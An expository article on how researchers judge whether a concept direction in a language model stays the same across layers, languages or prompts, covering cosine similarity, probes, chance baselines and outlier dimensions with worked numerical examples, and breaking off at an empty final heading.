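# Measuring whether a concept direction stays the same: cosine similarity, principal angles and representational similarity

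## Concept directions and the ways of comparing them

A concept direction is a vector inside a neural network that researchers take to represent a concept, such as positive sentiment, truthfulness or the refusal of a request. In a language model, a network that continues text piece by piece, researchers can measure how far the internal state points along this vector, which gives a running estimate of whether the concept is present. They can also add the vector to the internal state to push the model's writing towards the concept. After finding a direction in one part of the model with one set of texts, researchers often claim that it is the same, or different, in another part of the model, in another language or under another prompt. The measures behind these claims range from the angle between two vectors to scores that compare whole layers of the network. These measures capture different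 properties, so a direction can look stable by one and unstable by another.

### The residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, this vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an output from the vectors at that token and earlier ones, and adds the output to the token's vector. The running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because all layers pass information to one another through it and it does no processing itself.

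*Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and a hidden size of 4,096, which means that each layer produces a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token. A sentence of ten tokens therefore produces 320 vectors, one for each combination of layer and token position. Researchers call these vectors activations.

There are many places to look for a concept, so "the sentiment direction of Llama" is not yet well defined. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) make this complaint about the hypothesis itself, which says roughly that networks represent concepts as directions and has several competing formulations. They think a claim of this kind has to name the model, the location inside it, the concept and the texts.

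Every layer adds to a vector of fixed length, so activations at layer 10 and layer 25 have the same number of coordinates and can be compared directly. It is less clear whether the coordinates carry the same information at both layers. Elhage and colleagues note that what one layer adds stays in place unless a later layer removes it, which is some reason to think they do. But *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out that a vector added at layer 10 also changes the input to every later layer. Those layers respond non-linearly, so the resulting change at layer 25 can be quite different from the vector that was added.

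### Finding a direction

The simplest recipe needs two piles of texts, one with the concept and one without. A researcher runs the model on both, records the activation at a chosen layer and position, averages each pile and subtracts:

d = μ₁ − μ₀

The difference-in-means direction is μ₁ − μ₀, where μ₁ is the mean activation on texts with the concept and μ₀ is the mean activation on texts without it.

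The recipe doesn't specify which token position to use or what goes into the second pile. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) takes the activation at the last token of the prompt by default, while Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, average over all the tokens of a story after the first fifty. Scherbakov and colleagues build their piles from pairs of stories, one expressing the concept and one its opposite, and they treat the direction as defined by the pair rather than by the concept alone. Contrasting honesty with deception, for example, may give a different vector from contrasting honesty with tact.

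The other common method is a linear probe, a linear classifier that learns from labelled activations to predict whether the concept is present. For an activation h it computes the score

w · h + b

and predicts "present" when the score is above zero. Training, often by logistic regression, sets the vector w and the number b so that the scores fit the labels. The vector w is then also a concept direction.

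The two methods can give different vectors on the same data, as an example with a hidden size of 2 shows. Suppose two positive reviews have the activations (4, 3) and (2, 1), and two negative ones have (2, 3) and (0, 1). The means are (3, 2) and (1, 2), so the difference in means is (2, 0). This vector doesn't fully separate the classes, because it uses only the first coordinate, which is 2 for one positive and one negative review. A probe with w = (1, −1) and b = 0 does separate them, scoring both positive reviews 1 and both negative ones −1. Within each class, the reviews differ along the diagonal (1, 1), perhaps because one is longer than the other, and the probe's direction cancels that variation. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) gives a similar example in which the direction of truth is not at right angles to that of a second feature. There, logistic regression meets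 its training objective but misses the direction of truth, while the difference in means finds it.

How different are the two vectors? The usual answer is their cosine similarity, the dot product divided by the product of the lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

For u = (2, 0) and v = (1, −1), the dot product is 2 × 1 + 0 × (−1) = 2. The lengths are 2 and √2 ≈ 1.41, so the cosine is 2 / 2.83 ≈ 0.71 and the angle is 45 degrees. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular and −1 means opposite. The cosine does not depend on length, so (2, 0) and (200, 0) have a cosine of 1.

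### Reading and steering

To read a concept, a researcher takes the dot product of an activation with the direction, or the cosine between them, and treats a high value as a sign that the concept is present. To steer, the researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model generates text:

h → h + a·v

The vector v is then a steering vector, and a sets the strength. Length matters here, unlike in cosine similarity, because a longer vector changes the activation more. Scherbakov and colleagues therefore scale their vectors to length 1 and then multiply them by the typical activation length at the layer, so that a given strength is roughly comparable across layers.

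In one steering example, the researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B for a short social-media post on whether people can change their economic circumstances. Without steering, the model wrote that hard work and opportunity make change possible. They then took a direction that contrasts hardiness with helplessness and steered against it at layer 14, with a push half as long as a typical activation. With this steering, the model wrote that people stay in the economic bracket they were born into.

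Studies often use one vector both to read a concept and to steer the model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reads with a unit-length version of a direction and steers with a rescaled one. The definitions don't guarantee that a vector that detects a concept well will also steer well. In the two-coordinate model, suppose the inclination to write a cheerful word next equals the first coordinate. Adding (2, 0) raises it by 2. Adding the probe's vector, scaled to the same length, raises it by only 1.41, even though the probe is the better detector.

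### What "the same direction" can mean

Someone who says that a concept direction is stable between two settings may be making any of these claims:

- The vectors point the same way. A direction estimated in one setting has a high cosine with a direction estimated in the other.
- The readout carries over. A probe or direction fitted in one setting still tells texts with the concept from texts without it in the other.
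- The vectors do the same thing to the model. Adding them has the same effect on its later computation or its output, a relation known as functional equivalence.

In their work on truth, Marks and Tegmark treat visualizations of the geometry, tests of probes on new datasets and interventions on the model as separate lines of evidence. Lee and colleagues make a related distinction between a concept that a linear probe can decode and a concept that the model uses to produce its output.

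None of the claims implies the others. The table below extends the invented example to three more settings, with two positive and two negative texts in each. The probe from the short reviews, w = (1, −1) with b = 0, stays fixed. The last column gives the change in the model's tendency to write a cheerful word when a researcher adds the setting's own difference in means. That tendency equals the first coordinate in every setting except long reviews, where the later layers depend on the second.

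| Setting | Positive texts | Negative texts | Difference in means | Cosine with short reviews | Texts the probe gets right | Effect of adding the vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short reviews | (4, 3), (2, 1) | (2, 3), (0, 1) | (2, 0) | 1 | 4 of 4 | +2 |
| Long reviews | (4, 1), (2, 3) | (2, 1), (0, 3) | (2, 0) | 1 | 2 of 4 | 0 |
| French reviews | (3, 2), (1, 0) | (3, 4), (1, 2) | (0, −2) | 0 | 4 of 4 | 0 |
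| Tweets | (4, 6), (2, 4) | (2, 0), (0, −2) | (2, 6) | 0.32 | 0 of 4 | +2 |

In the long reviews, the difference in means is exactly the same as in the short ones, but the probe does no better than chance because the texts within each group now spread along the diagonal that the probe measures. Adding the vector also has no effect. The pattern is reversed in the French reviews, where the vector is perpendicular to the one from the short reviews but the probe makes no mistakes. In the tweets, the vector points well away from the original and the probe gets every text wrong, but adding the vector still shifts the output by 2, as it did in the short reviews.

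Real activation spaces have thousands of dimensions and rarely produce cases this contrived. In practice, the three kinds of stability may well tend to occur together, but experiments are needed to determine how closely. A high cosine similarity alone isn't enough to show this.

A researcher can compare the effects of two vectors in one context, or of one vector in two contexts. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) addresses the second comparison by examining whether the direction that most promotes a concept changes from one context to the next. If it does, even a fixed vector can become less effective.

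### What depends on it

Which claim matters depends on what someone wants to do with the direction. A company that wants to catch dangerous requests can run a probe on the activations its model already computes, which takes far less compute than having a second language model read every conversation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes such probes at Google DeepMind, which detect requests for help with cyberattacks from activations at one fixed layer in the middle of the model. A single probe can monitor every context only if the readout it learned in some contexts also works in the others. The main difficulty in the paper was that probes trained on short inputs did poorly on long ones. A high cosine between the old direction and one re-estimated on long inputs would not have solved this problem.

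Someone who wants to suppress deception with a single steering vector, across languages and throughout a long conversation, needs the vector to keep its effect. The French reviews in the table show that transfer of a readout does not guarantee this. A researcher who wants to know whether the model has one representation of truth or several may be interested in the angle between the vectors itself.

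### Measures beyond the cosine

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. Principal angles extend this comparison to subspaces, such as the planes that two sets of concept directions span. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. Each later one is the smallest angle between two vectors, one from each subspace, that are orthogonal to the vectors already chosen from their own subspace.

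Whole-layer scores, mainly canonical correlation analysis (CCA) and centered kernel alignment (CKA), can be computed without a concept direction. They measure the overall similarity between two tables of activations for the same texts, with one row per text. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) stress in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that many such scores ignore rotation by design, so rotating every activation in one table by 90 degrees doesn't change the score. A concept direction would rotate with the activations, so a high score can't show that it points the same way in both layers. At most, the score is evidence about whether a readout from one layer could work in the other once someone has found the right rotation.

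Transfer accuracy is the share of texts that a probe or direction from one setting classifies correctly when applied to labelled activations from another. It directly tests the claim about readouts.

An alignment map is a function, often a matrix plus an offset, that converts a vector at one layer into its counterpart at another. Researchers fit it on pairs of activations for the same texts. It can help test any of the three claims, depending on whether they then compare the mapped vector by cosine similarity, classify with it or steer with it. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) uses a learned map to replace one network's activations with another's and judges the match by how well the combined network performs, which is a test of function.

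The map also has to treat a direction used for steering differently from one used for probing. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, set out the rules for maps between two models, and the same algebra holds between layers. A steering vector is a displacement, so the researcher multiplies it by the map's matrix, and the offset cancels. A probe turns an activation into a score, so the researcher has to fit a second map in the reverse direction and multiply the probe by the transpose of that map's matrix. The two rules give the same result when the map is a pure rotation and the reverse map is its inverse. In general the results differ, so a direction may look unstable only because the researcher used the wrong rule.

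## Risk-taking directions compared across layers, and the cosine expected by chance

In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) measured cosines between concept directions at different layers of four open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Ministral-3-8B). They mainly wanted to know whether one direction controls both how much risk a model takes in a game and how much risk it claims to take in a questionnaire. Before comparing directions with one another, they had to check whether each direction stays the same from layer to layer, and they found that it mostly doesn't.

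### Nine ways to build a risk-taking direction

One of the study's two games is the Columbia Card Task. The model reads a description of 32 face-down cards and chooses how many to turn over. Each gain card adds points, but a loss card ends the round with a large penalty, so turning over more cards means taking more risk. The researchers built risk-taking directions in nine ways:

- Two methods use instructions for the game. One contrasts the prompt "Take maximum risks" with "Be extremely cautious", and the other contrasts an intention to seek gains with an intention to avoid losses.
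- Two methods use the model's own choices. In the simpler one, the researchers rank 32 versions of the game by the number of cards the model is inclined to turn over, then subtract the mean activation on the lower half from the mean on the upper half.
- Three methods use descriptions of a person who likes or avoids risk, and never mention the game.
- Two methods use personality traits that go with risk-taking in people, such as being outgoing and careless, and never mention risk.

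Most of these are difference-in-means directions from the last token of the prompt, scaled to length 1. RISK-PERSONA, which belongs with the descriptions of a person, instead uses replies that the model writes as a bold character and as a cautious one. The researchers average the activations over all the tokens of those replies before subtracting.

The researchers computed each direction separately at every second layer, from layer 8 to layer 22 or 24, so each method's "risk-taking direction" is a set of eight or nine vectors.

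### How quickly the cosine falls

For nearly every method, the absolute cosine between a direction and its version two layers away is about 0.5. Eight layers away, it is close to the value expected for random vectors. The pattern is similar in all four models.

A steady drift would produce about this much change. Suppose that every two layers the new vector keeps a component of 0.5 along the old one, and the rest of it points somewhere new at random. In thousands of dimensions the new part is almost perpendicular to everything that came before, so the cosines multiply. Eight layers make four such steps:

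0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.06

The low cosine at eight layers is therefore not evidence that the model switches from one representation of risk to another at a particular layer.

RISK-PERSONA is the exception, with an absolute cosine of still about 0.4 to 0.5 between layers 14 to 16 apart. Independent steps could produce this only if each two-layer step had a cosine of about 0.9. A simpler possibility is that the vectors at all layers share one fixed component. If that component makes up 45% of each vector's squared length and the remainders are unrelated, the cosine is 0.45 however far apart the layers are.

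The fixed component might come from vocabulary. The bold and cautious replies contain different words, so their token embeddings already differ before the first layer, and later layers may leave that difference in place. The other methods read both groups of texts at the same token, so the embeddings cancel. The paper doesn't test this explanation, and others are possible, such as a few coordinates with very large values. The stability brought no advantage in the steering tests, where RISK-PERSONA, like every method that used descriptions of a person, failed to change the model's play in either game by more than expected from the random controls.

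Those tests don't show whether a vector from layer 8 would still work at layer 16. Kocielnik and colleagues steered at several layers at once with each layer's own vector, so they didn't test one layer's vector at another layer.

### Comparing two concepts when both directions move

To summarize how similar two methods' directions are in a single number, a researcher can take the cosine at each layer and average the results, or average each method's vectors over the layers and take one cosine. Kocielnik and colleagues chose the first option, and report that the two results differ by a factor of about eight on their data. Their reason is that both directions rotate with depth. Comparing the directions within each layer cancels the shared rotation, while averaging over layers mixes vectors that are nearly perpendicular to one another.

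Rotation can't be the whole reason for the gap, as an example with four coordinates shows. Suppose method A gives (1, 0, 0, 0) and method B gives (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) at one layer, while A gives (0, 0, 1, 0) and B gives (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) at another. The cosine between A and B is 0.6 at both layers, even though A has turned by 90 degrees. The averages over the two layers are (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0) and (0.3, 0.4, 0.3, 0.4), and their cosine is also 0.6. But if B gives (0, 0, −0.6, 0.8) at the second layer, the averages are perpendicular, while the mean absolute cosine is still 0.6. The study uses absolute cosines, so changes in the cosine's sign between layers could account for part of the factor of eight.

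Averaging cosines within layers is the better choice for a study of steering, since it compares the vectors that researchers add at each layer. It also gave more stable results than the individual directions did. In a regression on all pairs of methods, the families that the two methods belonged to explained 60% of the variation in the cosine, and layer depth explained another 4.5%. Directions that changed the model's play were nearly perpendicular to directions that changed its questionnaire answers at every depth tested, so the angle between two directions can stay about the same across layers even as both directions change.

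### The same measurement in 29 models

Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, found large changes with depth in a much wider sample of 17 concepts, including sentiment, deception and negation, in 29 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Each direction is a difference in means from about 250 pairs of texts. Henry divides a model's layers into segments, each around a depth where the two groups of texts are especially well separated, and takes the absolute cosine between the directions at the first and last layers of each segment. This absolute cosine averages 0.285, and is below 0.5 for 91.5% of the combinations of concept and model and below 0.1 for 15.4%.

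The mean cosine depends heavily on choices in the analysis. Longer segments have lower cosines (correlation −0.53), so drawing the boundaries by another rule would change the mean even if the models stayed the same. Most combinations have more than one segment. Henry averages the segments within each combination first, so that each combination counts once, and notes that pooling all segments would give 0.342. The first version of the paper used a less consistent way of averaging and gave 0.233.

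The change from one layer to the next is easier to compare across studies. Henry measures it as 1 minus the absolute cosine between neighbouring layers and reports an average of 0.295, or a cosine of about 0.7. In the risk-taking study, a cosine of 0.5 over two layers would result from two independent changes, each with a cosine of √0.5 ≈ 0.71. The close match is partly luck, because the models and concepts differ and shallow models change more per layer than deep ones, but it suggests that the risk-taking directions are not unusually unstable.

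Sampling noise explains little of the drop, as far as Henry could check. Estimates of the same direction from separate halves of the texts had a mean cosine of 0.970 in seven models. However, Henry measured this where the concept separates the texts best, and the direction at the start of a segment is probably noisier.

Both studies compare raw coordinates, so a low cosine between two layers doesn't show whether an alignment map would carry the earlier direction onto the later one.

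### The cosine of two random vectors

Kocielnik and colleagues use the average absolute cosine between random vectors as their floor. Its size follows from a short argument. Take two vectors u and v of length 1 that point in independent random directions in d dimensions. Rotating both together leaves their cosine unchanged, so let v point along the first axis. The cosine is then u₁, the first coordinate of u. Its mean is 0, because u and −u are equally likely. The squares of u's coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/d. The standard deviation of the cosine is therefore

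1/√d

At d = 4,096, the width of Llama-3.1-8B, the standard deviation is 1/64 ≈ 0.016. The distribution is close to normal when d is large, so the average absolute cosine is about 0.0125. The cosine of 0.06 from four steps of 0.5 is four standard deviations above zero, though it would be hard to distinguish from zero on a plot that runs from 0 to 1.

A researcher who compares many pairs will find some larger cosines by chance. A grid of 32 layers contains 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 pairs. The largest of N independent normal values is roughly √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean, which here gives 3.5 × 0.016 ≈ 0.055. This approximation is slightly high, and the largest absolute cosine is typically about 0.05. Someone who reports only the best-matching pair of layers should compare its cosine with this maximum instead of 0.016. The maximum grows slowly with the number of pairs and would reach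 only about 0.08 for a million.

These thresholds are so low that almost any two vectors from a language model will exceed them. The calculation assumes that every direction is equally likely, but activations point in some directions more often than others.

### When a few directions hold much of the variance

Activations vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along most others. Two vectors built from them therefore have fewer ways to differ. Suppose that both have independent normal coordinates with mean 0 and variances λ₁, λ₂, …, λ_d. Their dot product has mean 0 and variance Σλᵢ², and the squared length of each vector averages Σλᵢ. The standard deviation of the cosine is then approximately

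√(Σλᵢ²) / Σλᵢ = 1/√d_eff, with d_eff = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

The effective dimension d_eff, also called the participation ratio, equals d when all the variances are equal and falls towards 1 as the variance concentrates in a single direction.

With an effective dimension of 60, the standard deviation of the cosine is 0.13, about eight times the value for 4,096 directions of equal variance. The largest of 496 absolute cosines would then be around 0.4. One direction holding 13% of the total variance is enough to lower the effective dimension to about 60, even if the other 4,095 share the rest equally.

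For vectors from two different layers, the cosine expected by chance also depends on how much the layers overlap, and is largest when both layers vary most along the same directions.

### Four baselines

A researcher can generate chance cosines in several ways, and each one answers a different question.

| Baseline | How to produce it | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic random vectors | Draw vectors with no preferred direction | Are the two directions closer than arbitrary vectors in a space of this width? |
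| Vectors from the activation covariance | Draw random vectors that vary as the activations do | Are they closer than the uneven spread of the activations would make them? |
| Shuffled labels | Assign "present" and "absent" to the texts at random and recompute the directions | Are they closer than directions from an arbitrary split of the same texts? |
| Unrelated concepts | Apply the same recipe to texts about something else | Is the similarity specific to this concept? |

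A larger effect than isotropic random vectors is weak evidence, because the comparison mostly reflects the model's width. In one experiment, Henry removed the concept direction from the activations at selected layers and measured how much closer together the two groups of texts moved. The separation fell by 66.3% on average, compared with 0.07% for a random direction, and the concept direction had a larger effect than all ten random ones in each of 472 combinations. Henry excluded cases where removing the concept direction didn't reduce the separation. The median ratio between the two effects was more than 2,500. But a random direction's expected squared cosine with any fixed direction is only 1/d, where d is the model's width, so the ratio roughly doubles when the width doubles. Henry therefore doesn't treat the ratio as a measure of how strong the effect is.

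Drawing from the covariance corrects for the uneven spread, but it treats the two layers as unrelated. Shuffled labels can go further, if the researcher uses the same random split at both layers. The two resulting vectors then describe the same accidental grouping of the same texts, and the residual stream carries part of that grouping forward. Their expected cosine isn't zero. Let xᵢ and yᵢ be the activations of text i at the two layers, after subtracting each layer's mean. The expected cosine is approximately

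mean(xᵢ · yᵢ) / √(mean‖xᵢ‖² × mean‖yᵢ‖²)

This comparison would help most in interpreting the curve in the risk-taking study. If directions computed from random splits of the texts also had a cosine of 0.5 when two layers apart, the curve would reflect how activations change with depth in general. A cosine of 0.9 for the random splits would instead mean that the risk-taking directions change unusually fast.

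For texts in matched pairs, the researcher would swap the labels within each pair. The relevant effective dimension is then that of the differences between paired texts, which Henry reports as 3 to 14 for most model families and 20 to 78 for Gemma-2. At 3 to 14, two unrelated shuffles would have an average absolute cosine of very roughly 0.2 to 0.5, provided that both layers vary along the same directions. The mean cosine of 0.285 between the start and end of a segment is within that range, so it may not be evidence that any of the original direction survives, even though it is far above isotropic chance.

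Kocielnik and colleagues shuffled the labels of directions instead of texts. They had two directions that changed the model's play and five that changed its questionnaire answers, and tested whether directions with the same label were more alike than they would be if the labels were assigned at random. There are only 21 ways to choose two directions out of seven, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/21 ≈ 0.048. All four models had exactly this p-value, and the researchers warn against treating it as evidence. Shuffling texts avoids the problem, since 32 versions of a game can be split into two labelled groups of 16 in about 600 million ways.

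Comparing a direction with those of other concepts can overturn a conclusion that the random baselines support. The researchers built twelve control directions, one of them from the instructions "Always turn over many cards" and "Always turn over few cards", which don't mention risk. In all four models, the direction from "Take maximum risks" was more similar to this control than to the other risk direction, which came from the intention to seek gains. In one model the cosines were 0.27 and 0.19, both more than ten times the isotropic standard deviation. The full prompt for "Take maximum risks" included an instruction to flip as many cards as possible. When the researchers removed all twelve control directions from the instruction-based vectors, only 32% of the vectors' effect on the model's play remained.

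Two directions derived from descriptions of risk-takers had cosines of 0.58 to 0.77 with each other. In a control comparison, one of them had a cosine of at most 0.036 with a direction for agreeing with the items of a risk questionnaire, so a general tendency to agree can't explain their similarity.

### Two differences from the same reference class

Concept directions can be similar because of how they are computed. Researchers often compare several concepts with the same set of neutral texts. If a and b are the mean activations for two concepts and c is the mean for the neutral texts, the directions are a − c and b − c. Both include −c, so they tend to point the same way even if a and b have nothing in common.

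Suppose that the three means are independent random vectors of the same length r in many dimensions. They are then nearly perpendicular to one another, and

(a − c) · (b − c) = a·b − a·c − c·b + c·c ≈ r²

Each difference has squared length r² + r² = 2r², so the cosine is r² / 2r² = 0.5. The three means form an equilateral triangle, whose sides meet at 60 degrees. The expected cosine falls to 0.2 if c is half as long as a and b, and rises to 0.8 if c is twice as long.

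Sampling noise has the same effect. If all three classes had identical true means, the two differences would still share the error in the estimate of c, and with equal numbers of texts their expected cosine would again be 0.5. Using separate neutral texts for each difference removes this shared error, but not the part of the cosine that comes from the true position of the neutral class.

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, compare directions for two kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B-IT, a chat model from Google. One direction separates harmful requests from ordinary factual questions, and the other separates questions about the model's own instructions from the same factual questions. Each direction is the weight vector of a support vector machine, a linear classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on both sides. The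 researchers fitted each classifier at layer 20 with ten prompts per class and found a cosine of 0.252 between the two directions.

The model has 3,584 dimensions, so the cosine between random isotropic directions has a standard deviation of 0.017, and a cosine of 0.252 is about 15 times as large. This doesn't prove that the directions have a common refusal component, because the shared factual questions could produce such a cosine without one. The value of 0.5 isn't an exact baseline here because it applies to differences in means, and the vector for harmful requests has a cosine of only 0.68 with the corresponding difference in means. Khindkar and Povarova conclude only that the directions are distinct but not perpendicular. Sharing the factual questions mostly raises the cosine, so it does little to weaken the claim that the directions are distinct, although noise from so few prompts could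 lower the cosine.

The researchers also found a cosine of 0.28 in the smaller Gemma-2-2B-IT and suggest that the angle is a consistent property of these two kinds of refusal. The shared class is a more serious problem for this suggestion. The triangle argument applies to activations from any model, so we would also expect similar cosines in both models from that argument.

Khindkar and Povarova check for this artefact by training another classifier to separate harmful requests directly from questions about the model's instructions, without using the factual questions. Along its direction, the harmful requests average +81.2, the factual questions +2.9 and the questions about instructions −78.4. The researchers conclude that this rules out the artefact, but three unrelated means of equal length would give the same pattern. If a, b and c are the means for the harmful requests, the questions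 about instructions and the factual questions, the component of c along a − b is proportional to c·a − c·b. This is close to zero when the means are unrelated, so c falls midway between a and b. The check shows that the two kinds of prompt differ from each other, but it doesn't establish what produces the 0.252.

A better test would use an unrelated concept with the same reference class. The researchers could keep the factual questions, replace the harmful requests with, say, requests for recipes, and recompute the cosine with the direction for questions about the model's instructions. A result near 0.25 would mean that the original cosine is not evidence about refusal.

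## A few outlier dimensions that dominate cosine similarity

A single very large coordinate can determine the cosine between two activations, even when the thousands of other coordinates are unrelated. In 2019, before researchers knew about this cause, Kawin Ethayarajh measured cosines between words in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, early language models that give a word a different vector in each sentence. Randomly chosen words had high cosines, and in the last layer of GPT-2 the vectors of any two words pointed in nearly the same direction. In later layers, two occurrences of one word in different sentences were hardly more alike than two random words. This tendency of activations to point in a few common directions is called anisotropy, and it seemed to mean that all activations lie in a narrow cone.

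Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced most of the effect to a few coordinates, often one to three. They call these coordinates rogue dimensions, and other researchers call them outlier dimensions.

### Splitting the cosine by coordinate

The cosine is a sum with one term for each coordinate:

cos(u, v) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The term uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) is coordinate i's contribution to the cosine similarity of u and v. Timkey and van Schijndel averaged each coordinate's contribution over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia, then divided by the average cosine to get its share of the anisotropy. They tested four transformers, each with 12 layers and 768 coordinates. If all 768 coordinates contributed equally, each share would be 0.13%. They also included Word2Vec and GloVe for comparison, older models that give each word one fixed vector of 300 numbers.

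| Model and layer | Average cosine of random tokens | Largest share | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.64 | 27.5% | 26.9% | 26.5% |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76.3% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88.4% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66.3% | 26.2% | 2.0% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Word2Vec | 0.13 | 3.1% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
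| GloVe | 0.10 | 10.5% | 9.6% | 9.5% |

In XLNet's last layer, one coordinate has an average value of 180, while the average for the others is about −0.08. After the researchers removed the five coordinates that contributed most to the average cosine between random tokens, that average was at most 0.25 in every layer of every model. Occurrences of the same word were again clearly more alike than random words. The cone therefore lies along a few coordinate axes, and the vectors are spread fairly evenly across the rest of the space.

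Cosine similarity can still be useful when the average cosine is high. If a coordinate has nearly the same value for every token, it adds about the same amount to every cosine, and the other coordinates still determine which pairs are most alike. To test whether this was the case, the researchers removed the coordinate that contributed most, recomputed all the cosines and correlated them with the originals. The new cosines explained only 2.8% of the variance in the originals in XLNet's last layer and 4.6% in layer 11 of BERT, so a single coordinate had largely determined which tokens looked similar in each layer.

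GPT-2's last layer was less extreme, with 81.9% after dropping one coordinate and 23.2% after dropping three. The paper prints identical values for three and five coordinates in all four transformers, which is probably a copying error, so the 23.2% may be the result of dropping five.

### Large values with little effect on the output

The outlier coordinates vary mostly with punctuation and position. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the first tokens of two texts have an average cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for pairs of tokens from other positions. Full stops also have distinctive values in these coordinates.

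Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether the model relies on these coordinates by setting each coordinate to zero in the last four layers, one at a time, and measuring how much the predicted probabilities changed over 10,000 predictions. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the coordinates that dominate the cosine barely changed the predictions. Three coordinates produce 97% of the average cosine in GPT-2's last layer, so two activations can differ greatly by this measure and still lead to almost the same output. The mismatch between a coordinate's effect on the cosine and its effect on predictions was smaller in BERT. Kovaleva and colleagues reported in the same year that removing outlier dimensions from BERT damages the model, so it is safer to leave such a coordinate out of a similarity score than to delete it from the network.

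The researchers also compared the cosines with human ratings of 4,577 pairs of words. They tried centring, which subtracts the average activation μ, and standardisation, which also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation:

zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Standardisation improved agreement with the ratings in every layer except BERT's early ones. Centring alone helped in most cases, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the outlier coordinates vary a lot between tokens. After standardisation, late layers matched the ratings at least about as well as middle layers. The loss of information about word meaning that earlier studies found in late layers was therefore partly an artefact of the similarity measure. A claim that a concept fades or changes with depth could be wrong for the same reason.

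### A constant offset and a variable coordinate

An example with 1,000 coordinates shows why centring sometimes fails. Suppose that 999 coordinates are independent standard normal values and the last one equals 30 in every vector. For two unrelated vectors, the last coordinate adds 900 to the dot product and the others add about 0. The squared length of each vector is about 900 + 999 = 1,899, so the cosine is

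900 / 1,899 ≈ 0.47

Without the large coordinate, the cosine would be 0, give or take 0.03. If the other 999 coordinates have a cosine of ρ, the full cosine is about 0.47 + 0.53ρ. This compresses values between 0 and 1 into the range from 0.47 to 1, but the order of the pairs stays roughly the same.

Now suppose that the last coordinate is 30 in a random half of the vectors and −30 in the other half. The cosine of two unrelated vectors is 0.47 or −0.47. The average cosine over many pairs, which is the usual measure of anisotropy, is 0, so it doesn't reveal that the large coordinate dominates each cosine. The effective dimension of these vectors is only 4.4.

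| Version of the cosine | Last coordinate always 30 | Last coordinate 30 or −30 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.47 | 0.47 or −0.47 |
| After centring | 0 | 0.47 or −0.47 |
| After standardising | 0 | 0 |
| After dropping the coordinate | 0 | 0 |

The values are for unrelated vectors and leave out random variation of a few hundredths. A coordinate that never varies has a standard deviation of 0, so a researcher has to drop it instead of standardising it.

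### Which comparisons of directions this harms

Subtracting one mean from another cancels any constant offset the activations share, so centring the activations first doesn't change a difference-in-means direction. The high cosines that Ethayarajh found between activations therefore don't imply high cosines between difference-in-means directions.

The offset does matter when a researcher measures a concept by the cosine between an activation and a direction. Suppose the direction has length 1 and a component of 0.1 along the large coordinate, perhaps from sampling error. In the example with a constant value of 30, activations have a length of about 43.6, so this coordinate adds 30 × 0.1 / 43.6 ≈ 0.07 to the cosine for every text. Within one layer, a threshold fitted to the data can account for this shift. If another layer or language lacks the offset, its cosines will be lower even if the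 concept is equally present. The offset also makes each activation longer, which reduces every other coordinate's contribution to the cosine by 27%.

A coordinate with high variance affects both kinds of comparison. Suppose it has a standard deviation of 30, the other 999 coordinates each have a standard deviation of 1, and there are 100 texts in each group. The sampling error in the difference between the two group averages then has an expected square of 900 × 2/100 = 18 in the high-variance coordinate and 999 × 2/100 ≈ 20 in all the others together. If the concept shifts the activations by a vector of length 5, the squared length of the estimated direction is about 25 + 20 + 18 = 63.

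Suppose that at a later layer the large coordinate has the same value for each text as before, but every other coordinate has changed completely. If the directions at the two layers are computed from the same texts, their cosine will be roughly 18/63 ≈ 0.29, although nothing of the concept's original direction remains. With different texts at each layer, the cosine would be negative as often as positive.

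This case is realistic because an outlier often stays in the same coordinate from layer to layer. Timkey and van Schijndel observed this in their models and attributed it to the residual connections between layers.

Outlier dimensions could also account for some of the unusual stability of RISK-PERSONA, the risk-taking direction that averages over whole replies. If the bold and cautious replies differ in sentence length, they also differ in how often full stops occur, so a coordinate that responds to full stops will differ between the two averages at every layer. Computing each coordinate's contribution to the cosine would show whether a few coordinates make it high.

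### Checking a cosine between two directions

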